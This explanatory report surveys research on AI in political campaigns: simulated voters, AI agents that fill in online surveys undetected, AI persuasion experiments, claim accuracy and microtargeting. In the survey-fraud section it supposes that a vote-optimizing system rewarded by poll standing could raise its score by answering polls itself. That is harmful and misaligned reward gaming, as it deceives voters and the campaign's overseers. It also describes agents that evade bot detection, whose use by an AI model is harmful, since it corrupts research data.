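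The right rule also depends on who takes part in the experiment. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) deals with experiments whose only purpose is to choose the best option at the end. A campaign that tests messages on a paid survey panel is in roughly that position, because the votes of a few thousand respondents hardly matter. A system that experiments on the campaign's whole voter list is also campaigning while it tests, so each weak message wastes a contact. Settling on one message sooner reduces that waste but increases the risk of choosing the wrong one.

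Changes in public opinion can bias an adaptive test. If Marsh's support is rising for other reasons, the leading message will get most of its respondents in the later weeks, when support is higher, and will look stronger than it is. EGAP's guide *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* suggests assigning some people in every wave by a fixed split and weighting the results to remove the bias.

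### Simulated voters

Simulated voters would almost eliminate the cost of respondents. A campaign could put the same message to a million of them overnight.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments on Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results did not explain the accuracy. But the version later published in *Nature* also reported that the model systematically overestimated the size of effects.

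A model whose predictions correlate highly with results across many different experiments may still be unable to choose among 20 similar messages for one candidate. Suppose the true effects in a varied collection of experiments have a standard deviation of five points. Predictions that correlate with them at 0.85 would typically miss by about 2.6 points. An error of that size is small enough to tell a strong intervention from a useless one, but it is five times the standard deviation of the true effects of ads in the 2020 races below the presidency.

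Later tests found problems with both the size of effects and the differences between groups. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models the same survey experiment that people had taken. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size. A campaign needs to know the size of an effect to decide whether a message is worth its cost.

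Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested how well AI models predict how particular people voted. They took respondents from surveys of the 2012, 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections, gave two models each person's age, race, gender, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked who that person had voted for. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time, and the overall vote shares they predicted were within about three points of the real ones. The errors within groups were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the Democratic share among men about 11 points too low in 2020, and across the three elections the gap it predicted between men and women was about three times the real one. If Marsh were a Democrat, a system relying on these answers might not target men who would have voted for her.

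Running more simulations does not fix this. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, so asking again mostly reproduced the same errors. Surveying more real people brings an estimate closer to the truth, but adding simulated voters makes the estimate seem more certain while leaving the model's built-in assumptions uncorrected. Instructions can also backfire. When Qi and colleagues told Claude to avoid under-representing voters' racial or ethnic communities, its largest error for a racial group in 2020 roughly doubled. Leaving gender out of the voter descriptions worked better, reducing the largest gender error by 42% with almost no loss of accuracy.

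Turnout may be even harder to simulate. Qi and colleagues left out nonvoters, so their accuracy figures don't apply to the choice between voting and staying home. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had models play the parliament's members in 47 important votes. The best model predicted most votes for and against correctly but almost never predicted an abstention, although members abstained about 6% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about turnout, because abstaining in parliament is a deliberate act, unlike forgetting to vote.

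Real data can improve the simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies it had not seen were 36% better aligned with people's answers. A company with a large archive of campaign tests could do the same, though the 2018 and 2020 ads suggest that some of what its model learned would soon be out of date.

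van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose using simulated answers alongside real ones instead of replacing them. In methods of this kind, the model predicts everyone's answers, a smaller number of people give real ones, and the researcher uses the differences to correct the predictions. If the model is good, the experiment needs fewer people. If it is bad, the campaign gains little but is not misled. A campaign could also have simulated voters discard the worst of 1,000 drafts and then test the remaining 20 on people.

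Before trusting a simulator, a campaign should record the simulator's predictions and compare them with real answers collected afterward. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions in a local survey before anyone had answered them, so the model could not have memorized the results. Qi and colleagues used elections that were long over, which makes their test easier than predicting the next one. Checking the simulator matters even more if a campaign also trains its message-writing model on simulated voters, because training would reward messages that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

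### AI answers in real surveys

A campaign that pays for human respondents may also get some simulated respondents. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys as an invented person. The agent remembers its earlier answers, moves the mouse as a person would and makes typing errors that fit that person's level of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive people and simple bots.

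Westwood also calculated how few such agents it would take to make polls of a close race misleading. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers, all for the same candidate, would have changed who was ahead.

Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. His team flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outsiders check its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, including Gordon, answered in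 *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behavior over time.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the most useful figures, because they also ran their detection tests on people they had met in person. Only 2.4% of those people failed, while the failure rate on seven online platforms ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% for respondents from Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text, so the figures are not exact counts of AI agents, but they do show that the choice of platform matters a lot.

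One agent escaped detection every time, but its designer knew all the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money with it. A rival campaign would have a different motive. Its 52 fake answers would cost about $324, and the main obstacle would be getting the fake accounts accepted by the platform and selected for the poll. The same calculation applies to a vote-optimizing system whose reward is its candidate's standing in online polls. If the system can open accounts and fill in forms, the cheapest way to raise its score may be to answer the polls itself rather than persuade voters.

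Randomized survey tests are harder to corrupt than polls because random assignment spreads fake respondents across all groups. If 10% of respondents are agents that ignore the message, a two-point effect shrinks to 1.8 points, and the ranking of messages stays the same on average. Agents that react to the message are more dangerous. Westwood found that his agent could often guess a study's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it. In a message test, such agents would favor messages that a language model would rate as persuasive, and the campaign would be relying on simulated voters without knowing it.

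## How persuasive AI-written messages and conversations are

Researchers have measured AI persuasion with the same kind of randomized survey experiment that campaigns use to test ads. On policy questions, a conversation with a leading model typically moved people's answers by about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was much smaller when Americans chose between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, whom they already knew well. The results also depend on the comparison group. Some experiments compared people who talked to an AI with people who received no persuasion, while others compared them with people who watched an ad, chatted with a champion debater or talked to an AI that argued for the other candidate.

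### Single messages and conversations

The simplest thing a vote-optimizing system can send is a static message, which people can read but not answer. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 participants that reading LLM-written messages changed people's views on policies. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used 24 models of very different sizes to write 720 messages about 10 US political issues, and tested them on nearly 26,000 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but with diminishing returns.

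The British experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested their reward model also compared static messages with conversations. They used 19 models to argue for 707 political positions, and about 77,000 adults took part between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after talking to the AI. They could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

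Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the AI. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more. So a message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If Ellen Marsh could get twice as many people to read such a message as to hold a conversation, the message would have the larger total effect.

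Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. Their study was smaller, and small studies can easily miss a difference of three points, so the British result is probably the better guide. But it doesn't prove that interaction itself persuades people, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for more arguments than a 200-word text.

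### What makes a model more persuasive

Bigger models were more persuasive in conversation too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adds 1.6 points to its effect. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI does not disclose its post-training methods, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the later version more persuasive.

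The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The simplest, which told the model to be as persuasive as it could, had an average effect of 8.3 points. A prompt to supply plenty of facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points. Two techniques that campaigners use did worse than the simplest prompt: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making a case. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

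The researchers also tried two ways of training for persuasion. Fine-tuning models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. The other method used the reward model to score candidate replies and send the participant only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 on freely downloadable models, but only about 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 on leading commercial models.

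A simple formula helps to explain the gap. If the candidate replies differ in persuasiveness along a bell curve, then at each turn:

gain from choosing the best-rated reply ≈ *m* × *r* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the replies' true persuasive effects, and *r* is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's predictions. The number *m* depends on how many replies there are to choose from. It is 1.63 for the 12 replies in the second experiment and 1.87 for the 20 in the third, so going from 12 to 20 raises the gain by only about 15%. If a model writes nearly the same reply every time, *s* is small and choosing among the replies gains little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the reward model helped leading models less.

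Their method may also understate what a campaign could achieve, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same prompt. Choosing among replies from all eight prompts would have offered more variety.

The result for small models matters most to campaigns that want to avoid the AI developers' rules. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the reward model was trained on conversations in which people stated their opinions before and after. No report mentions any such ratings from the Wisconsin texting assistant, so even a busy campaign chatbot would not automatically collect the data needed to train a reward model.

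### Persuading people about candidates

Many voters have already made up their minds about the candidates in an election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion during three national campaigns. In the United States in 2024, they randomly assigned 2,306 participants to talk to an AI that supported either Harris or Trump. In 2025 they repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians (Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre) and 2,118 Poles (Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki). Participants rated their preference from 0 (entirely for one candidate) to 100 (entirely for the other).

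After the conversation, the two groups' average preferences differed by 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI, which was allowed to use facts.

These figures are not directly comparable with the British ones, because they measure the distance between two groups that AIs had pushed in opposite directions. In Canada, the pro-Carney AI moved people 4.6 points toward Carney, and the pro-Poilievre AI moved people 5.2 points toward Poilievre, so each accounts for about half of the gap. If the same was true in the United States, one side's AI moved the average participant about 1.4 points. Campaign ads in the 2020 presidential race moved ratings by 0.8 points on average, so the conversations had a slightly larger effect. They moved the other side's supporters more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political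 Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In these results a point is one participant in a hundred:

| Election | Candidate | Gain in stated votes, compared with people who talked to the opponent's AI |
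|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, first round | Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

The American participants also became about two points more likely to say they would vote at all when the AI supported their own candidate rather than the opponent. The researchers found no reliable effect like this in Canada.

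Settled opinions probably explain part of the gap between countries. A statistical model based mostly on people's first answers accounted for 94% of the variation in their final answers in the United States, but only 79% in Canada and Poland. A smaller experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs also fits this explanation, since most voters had probably thought less about that subject than about the presidency. Among 193 people without an extreme view, those who talked to an AI arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more favorable than those who talked to one arguing for "no". For a little-known candidate like Marsh, the effect may be closer to the Canadian result than to the American one. This is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the AI models and the instructions.

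### AI against campaign ads

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with an ad. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video ad arguing that immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others talked to an AI that made the same case, and a control group watched a video unrelated to politics.

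The researchers then counted how many people supported the policy, so a point is again one person in a hundred. The ad raised support by 13.5 points and the AI by 20.3. On the minimum wage, AI arguing against an increase to $15 an hour raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the ad on that subject blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points, using a result from their own earlier experiment adjusted for differences between the two samples.

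*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which tested an older model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Better models may explain the change, but people also spent longer with the AI, which wrote 614 words in a typical conversation. The experiment shows how each format affects people who complete it, but provides little evidence about which one wins more votes for the same money.

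In the second experiment, in November 2025, each AI argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most answers (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These averages are uncertain because the effects varied widely between issues and sides, but the order was the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are more precise, the effect was 16.7 points for Claude and 10.7 for Grok. Marsh could therefore gain several points by switching models, more than the reward model added to any leading model.

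The models hardly ever refused. In the first experiment, they argued the assigned side in every conversation. In the second, they did so in all but one, where Claude discussed both sides of the question instead. Lin and colleagues also had models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek argue for named candidates. A model is therefore unlikely to stop a campaign that ignores its developer's rules on political use.

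### AI against debaters and canvassers

Unlike ads, volunteers and paid canvassers can answer questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. All the persuaders argued about the same 10 policy questions, and the table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

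| Persuader | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second round, they spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their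 persuasiveness improved so little that the difference could be due to chance.

No individual human persuader did better than the AI's average. The best of them, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

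The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In this experiment they had to type to strangers, which is a different skill from talking on a doorstep. The result suggests that AI would do better than volunteers at answering texts, which is what the Wisconsin group used it for, but it is not evidence that campaigns should replace door-knockers with a chatbot.

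The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the message length and speed of elite debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better or worse than the coached debaters.

Campaign texts are closer to the slow version. A person reading on a phone may not want 294 words, and many texting services charge by length. Marsh's system might therefore have to give up much of its persuasive advantage to keep people reading, though it would still be far cheaper than a debater.

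### Many claims, delivered fast

The leading explanation for AI's persuasiveness is information density, the number of factual claims that an AI fits into a conversation. A language model can produce a dozen statistics in a single reply on almost any subject, while a person has to remember each one or look it up.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that could be fact-checked. Prompts that produced more of these claims were also more persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.76, but it is based on only eight prompts, and the plausible range runs from almost zero to almost one. Across all combinations of model, prompt and training, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasive effect.

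A correlation of this kind could arise if a more capable model both knew more facts and argued better. Two experiments tested the role of facts more directly. Lin and colleagues told some of their AIs to avoid facts and evidence, and the gap between the two sides' AIs shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki AI even moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent.

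The other test used the slowed-down AI in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The limits cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and somewhat lower on making them feel understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds roughly as much persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over people.

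Neither test fully isolates the effect of facts. Chen and colleagues point out that telling a model not to use evidence may make it worse at arguing in general. Slowing an AI down changes the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of claims, and a person who waits 92 seconds for each reply has more time to think of objections.

Chen and colleagues also produced the best evidence against the simple theory that more information makes AI more persuasive. They used the exact information prompt from the British study, and on average it made no difference. In their second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points with a plain prompt to 20.3, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The prompt made the models cite more sources and numbers, but conversations that contained more sources and numbers were no more persuasive.

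Persuasion was instead associated with suggesting an action, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative. GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. These suggestions may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, because an AI is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already starting to agree. The analysis also rated how prominent sources and numbers were on a five-point scale, which is not the same as counting claims.

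Facts therefore seem important, since removing them reduced persuasion so much, but adding more does not help every model. This gives Marsh a reason to test prompts on the model she uses. If she had applied a lesson from GPT-4o in 2025 to GPT-5, she might have lost nine points.

### How accurate the claims were

If the number of claims persuades people, it matters whether the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of nearly 467,000 claims from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the same messages, and their scores correlated with the AI's at 0.84. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. This standard is lenient because a claim can meet it and still be partly wrong.

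The changes that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Under the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model reduced the accuracy of downloadable models by 2.2 percentage points. Newer and larger models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more often than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

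The researchers then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, prompt, training and personalization should have been most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup. People who had disagreed at the start moved by 26.5 points. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average setup produced 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one.

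This does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence from setups that made the same total number of claims, where those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, who worked on both the British study and the one by Lin and colleagues, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors look more like a by-product of having to keep producing facts, since a model may run out of accurate ones and move on to weaker ones.

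Voters are unlikely to spot inaccurate claims themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A campaign can therefore reduce inaccuracies by choosing its model carefully and checking what it writes.

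AI-written messages may also contain more errors when they support one party than another. In the candidate experiments, the AIs were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* by the political scientists Vargiu and Nai (2025). Nature Asia (2025) quotes their warning that imbalances in what the models "know" can spread uneven inaccuracies even when the models are told to be truthful. Two rival campaigns could therefore give the same model the same instructions to be truthful and still send voters different amounts of false information.

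### How long the effect lasts

A change of opinion is useful to a campaign only if it lasts until people vote. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the effect remained. In the candidate experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

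The longest follow-up is less encouraging for campaigns. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* surveyed its participants again in September 2026, about ten months after most of them had taken part. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

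If a conversation with Marsh's AI had the same initial effect of 12.9 points, about five points would remain on election day if it took place one month before, and about two if it took place ten months before. She would do better to save most of her conversations for the last weeks, when her opponent's texts would also be arriving. She could also have the AI write to the same people again, but the researchers say the effect of repeated conversations still needs to be studied.

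### From a paid survey to a campaign

All of these experiments took place in surveys, where people had agreed to take part and nothing else competed for their attention. The British studies and the comparison with ads recruited participants through Prolific, which pays them for their time. Money doesn't fully explain their participation, since people in the first British study could have collected their fee after two turns and went on for seven on average. But they had all signed up for surveys, whereas in Wisconsin fewer than 1% of those who got a text replied to it. The people who ignored the text might have reacted differently to a conversation than the survey participants did, even if they had agreed to have one.

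Nature Asia notes that people in the candidate experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which many voters would not know in a real campaign. This could have made participants more wary and the effects smaller than they would be in a real campaign. But people who know they are in an experiment sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which would make the effects look larger. The 1.9 points that remained after months suggest this isn't the full explanation, because few people would keep up a polite answer for so long.

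Most of the outcomes were opinions on a scale rather than choices, and a person whose view of a tax softens may base their vote on other issues. The candidate experiments come closer to an election because they asked about votes, but participants were stating their intentions minutes after a one-sided conversation.

The most recent of these experiments ended in May 2026, so none measured the newer models that campaigns could buy by the November midterms. Those models could be more persuasive, since model size and post-training both affected persuasiveness. But this isn't certain, because GPT-4.5 was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, even though it was thought to be considerably larger.

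Finally, the AI in these experiments usually had no reputation for political bias, whereas a campaign's chatbot openly works for one side and its opponents can point that out. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The AI was less persuasive when people had first read that it was politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for what most economists believe, but Marsh's assistant would be trying to win votes, and her opponent could truthfully warn voters that it was biased.

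## What targeting and personalization add

Targeting can involve three separate decisions: whom to contact, which ready-made message to send each group, and whether to write a new message for one person. Suppose Ellen Marsh has a million voters on her list and can afford 400,000 texts. She could send one text to the 400,000 people most likely to respond to it. She could send her bus text to villages and a text about rent to towns. Or an AI could write to Mrs. Hale on Mill Lane about the bus her son takes home from work.

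Choosing whom to contact is the least disputed of these. It helps whenever some people are easier to persuade or mobilize than others, even if everyone gets the same message. The Obama campaign used responsiveness scores for this purpose. Such targeting doesn't always require detailed personal data. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* (2026) describes a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 political parties, that combined poll results with municipal data to work out where the parties' supporters and potential supporters lived.

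A candidate may gain most by targeting groups that lean toward the opponent, according to a mathematical model by Eldar and Hidir (2025) in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*. In the model, political content prompts voters to work out what they want, and some people in those groups then decide not to vote. This result is theoretical and depends heavily on a published estimate of how burdensome people find voting.

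### When matching messages to groups helps

Matching helps only if two things are true. The best message must differ between groups, and the campaign's data must reveal who belongs to which group. Suppose half of Marsh's voters live in villages and half in towns, and her two texts raise her support by these amounts:

| Message | Villages | Towns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late buses, sent to everyone | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points |
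| Rent, sent to everyone | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points |
| Buses to villages, rent to towns | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |

Matching raises the average effect from two points to three. But if the rent text moved people in towns by only half a point, the bus text would work better everywhere and matching would add nothing. Villagers would still respond to the bus text three times as strongly as townspeople, so Marsh would have a reason to contact them first while sending everyone the same text.

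Errors in the data reduce the gain. If Marsh's records put a share *q* of voters in the right group, the average effect of matching is:

3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Matching gains an average of three points with perfect records, 2.5 with records that are 75% accurate, and two with records no better than a coin toss, the same as sending everyone one text. When one group is much larger, matching can even gain less than a single text. If 80% of her voters lived in villages, sending everyone the bus text would gain 2.6 points on average, more than matching with records that are 75% accurate.

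Political scientists disagree about how often the best message differs between groups. In a large study of presidential ads, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that the ads' effects varied little from person to person or from ad to ad. If that holds generally, targeting messages to different groups can add little.

### Choosing among ready-made ads

Ben Tappin and colleagues compared matching ads to people with the strongest alternative, showing everyone the single best ad. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed many different video ads to more than 23,000 people in 2022. Some ads were about the US Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) and others were about universal basic income. A machine-learning model used the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. The researchers then showed more than 5,000 new people either the best ad overall, a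 random ad or the ad the model had picked for them.

Matching ads to one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. If the best single ad moved people by one point, matched ads would move them by up to 1.7 points. Matching on several characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, added nothing further. The gain varied a lot between the two policies studied, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

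The number of survey answers needed may explain why using more characteristics did not help. By the formula for survey tests, Marsh needs about 78,400 answers to detect a one-point difference between two messages. She needs twice as many to detect it separately in villages and towns. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide voters into 16 groups, which would take about 1.25 million answers. A statistical model can work with fewer by assuming, for example, that age matters in the same way for men and women, but it will choose the wrong ads where that assumption fails. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that sales records let advertisers keep improving their targeting, but campaigns have no equivalent records.

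Matching ads to individual voters worked for one group in an experiment held six days before the 2020 presidential election. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa showed 1,500 people one of five real ads attacking Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model trained on their answers then picked the ad it predicted would be most damaging for each of 900 others. Among people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, matching reduced the share who intended to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points compared with random ads. It had no significant effect on Democrats or Republicans.

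That result probably shows matching at its best. Jacobs-Harukawa selected ads that were clearly aimed at different audiences and avoided any that seemed likely to beat all the others, so the experiment began with the variety that matching needs. It compared matching with showing a random ad, which is easier to beat than the best single ad. The vote estimate rests on fewer than 600 people, and it was not statistically significant under a different standard method of analysis.

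### Writing a message for one person

With a language model, a campaign can personalize messages without paying someone to write thousands of versions. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether personalization makes messages more persuasive. Their 8,587 participants reported characteristics such as age, education, religion and party. Some then got a GPT-4 message based on one to nine of these facts, some got one based on false facts about them, and some got the best message GPT-4 could write without personal data. The table shows how far each type moved opinion compared with a control group.

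| Issue | Accurate personal data | False personal data | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 points | 8.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 points | 4.2 points | 11.9 points |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 points | 1.0 point | 8.4 points |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 points | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |

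On average, the difference in persuasiveness between messages written with accurate data about the person and messages written without any could be due to chance. On China and NATO, however, the personalized messages were clearly less persuasive than the generic ones. Adding more facts about the person made no reliable difference, and no single characteristic was more useful than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The strongest argument about an issue may not depend on who is reading it. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what people of a given description believe. Or it may have reduced each group to its most common opinion and written messages that felt like stereotypes. Qi and colleagues found that Claude exaggerated the voting gap between men and women, which is the kind of error that would cause this. If Marsh's system assumed every young renter was a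 left-wing student, a text based on that assumption might put off many of them.

Argyle and colleagues similarly found that messages GPT-4 wrote for the individual changed opinions about as much as generic ones. Their two experiments, one about immigration and the other about what schools teach, included about 3,700 Americans. When the researchers had an AI summarize each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries for the two kinds of message were largely alike, so the personalized messages seem to have made the same case in different words. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller gain.

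The British conversation experiments were large enough to detect a small effect from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting people's initial opinions and reasons in the AI's instructions, training models on conversations labeled with personal data, and using a reward model to choose replies based partly on such data. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points on the 0–100 scale, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. None added more than one point, which is less than half the gain from prompting the AI to supply facts. Because an AI also learns about people from what they write during a conversation, the experiments measured only the added benefit of having more information from the start.

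A gain of 0.43 points would have made little difference in Wisconsin, where about 10,000 people replied to the texting assistant. Even if each point on the scale were worth one vote per hundred people, a generous assumption, that gain would have added 43 votes. Personalization could still be worth doing for a campaign that already has the data, since adding a few facts to an AI's instructions costs almost nothing.

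A system can also send a generic message whenever a personalized one would do worse. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, therefore argues that the useful question is which kind of personalization helps most, and by how much. Marsh's system can't measure this from one message to Mrs. Hale, because nobody else gets the same message. Measuring it would take a randomized experiment with thousands of voters.

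### Why some studies find larger effects

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from commercial advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz and colleagues reported three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. They matched ads to people's extraversion or openness to experience, two personality traits that researchers can estimate from Facebook likes. Matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

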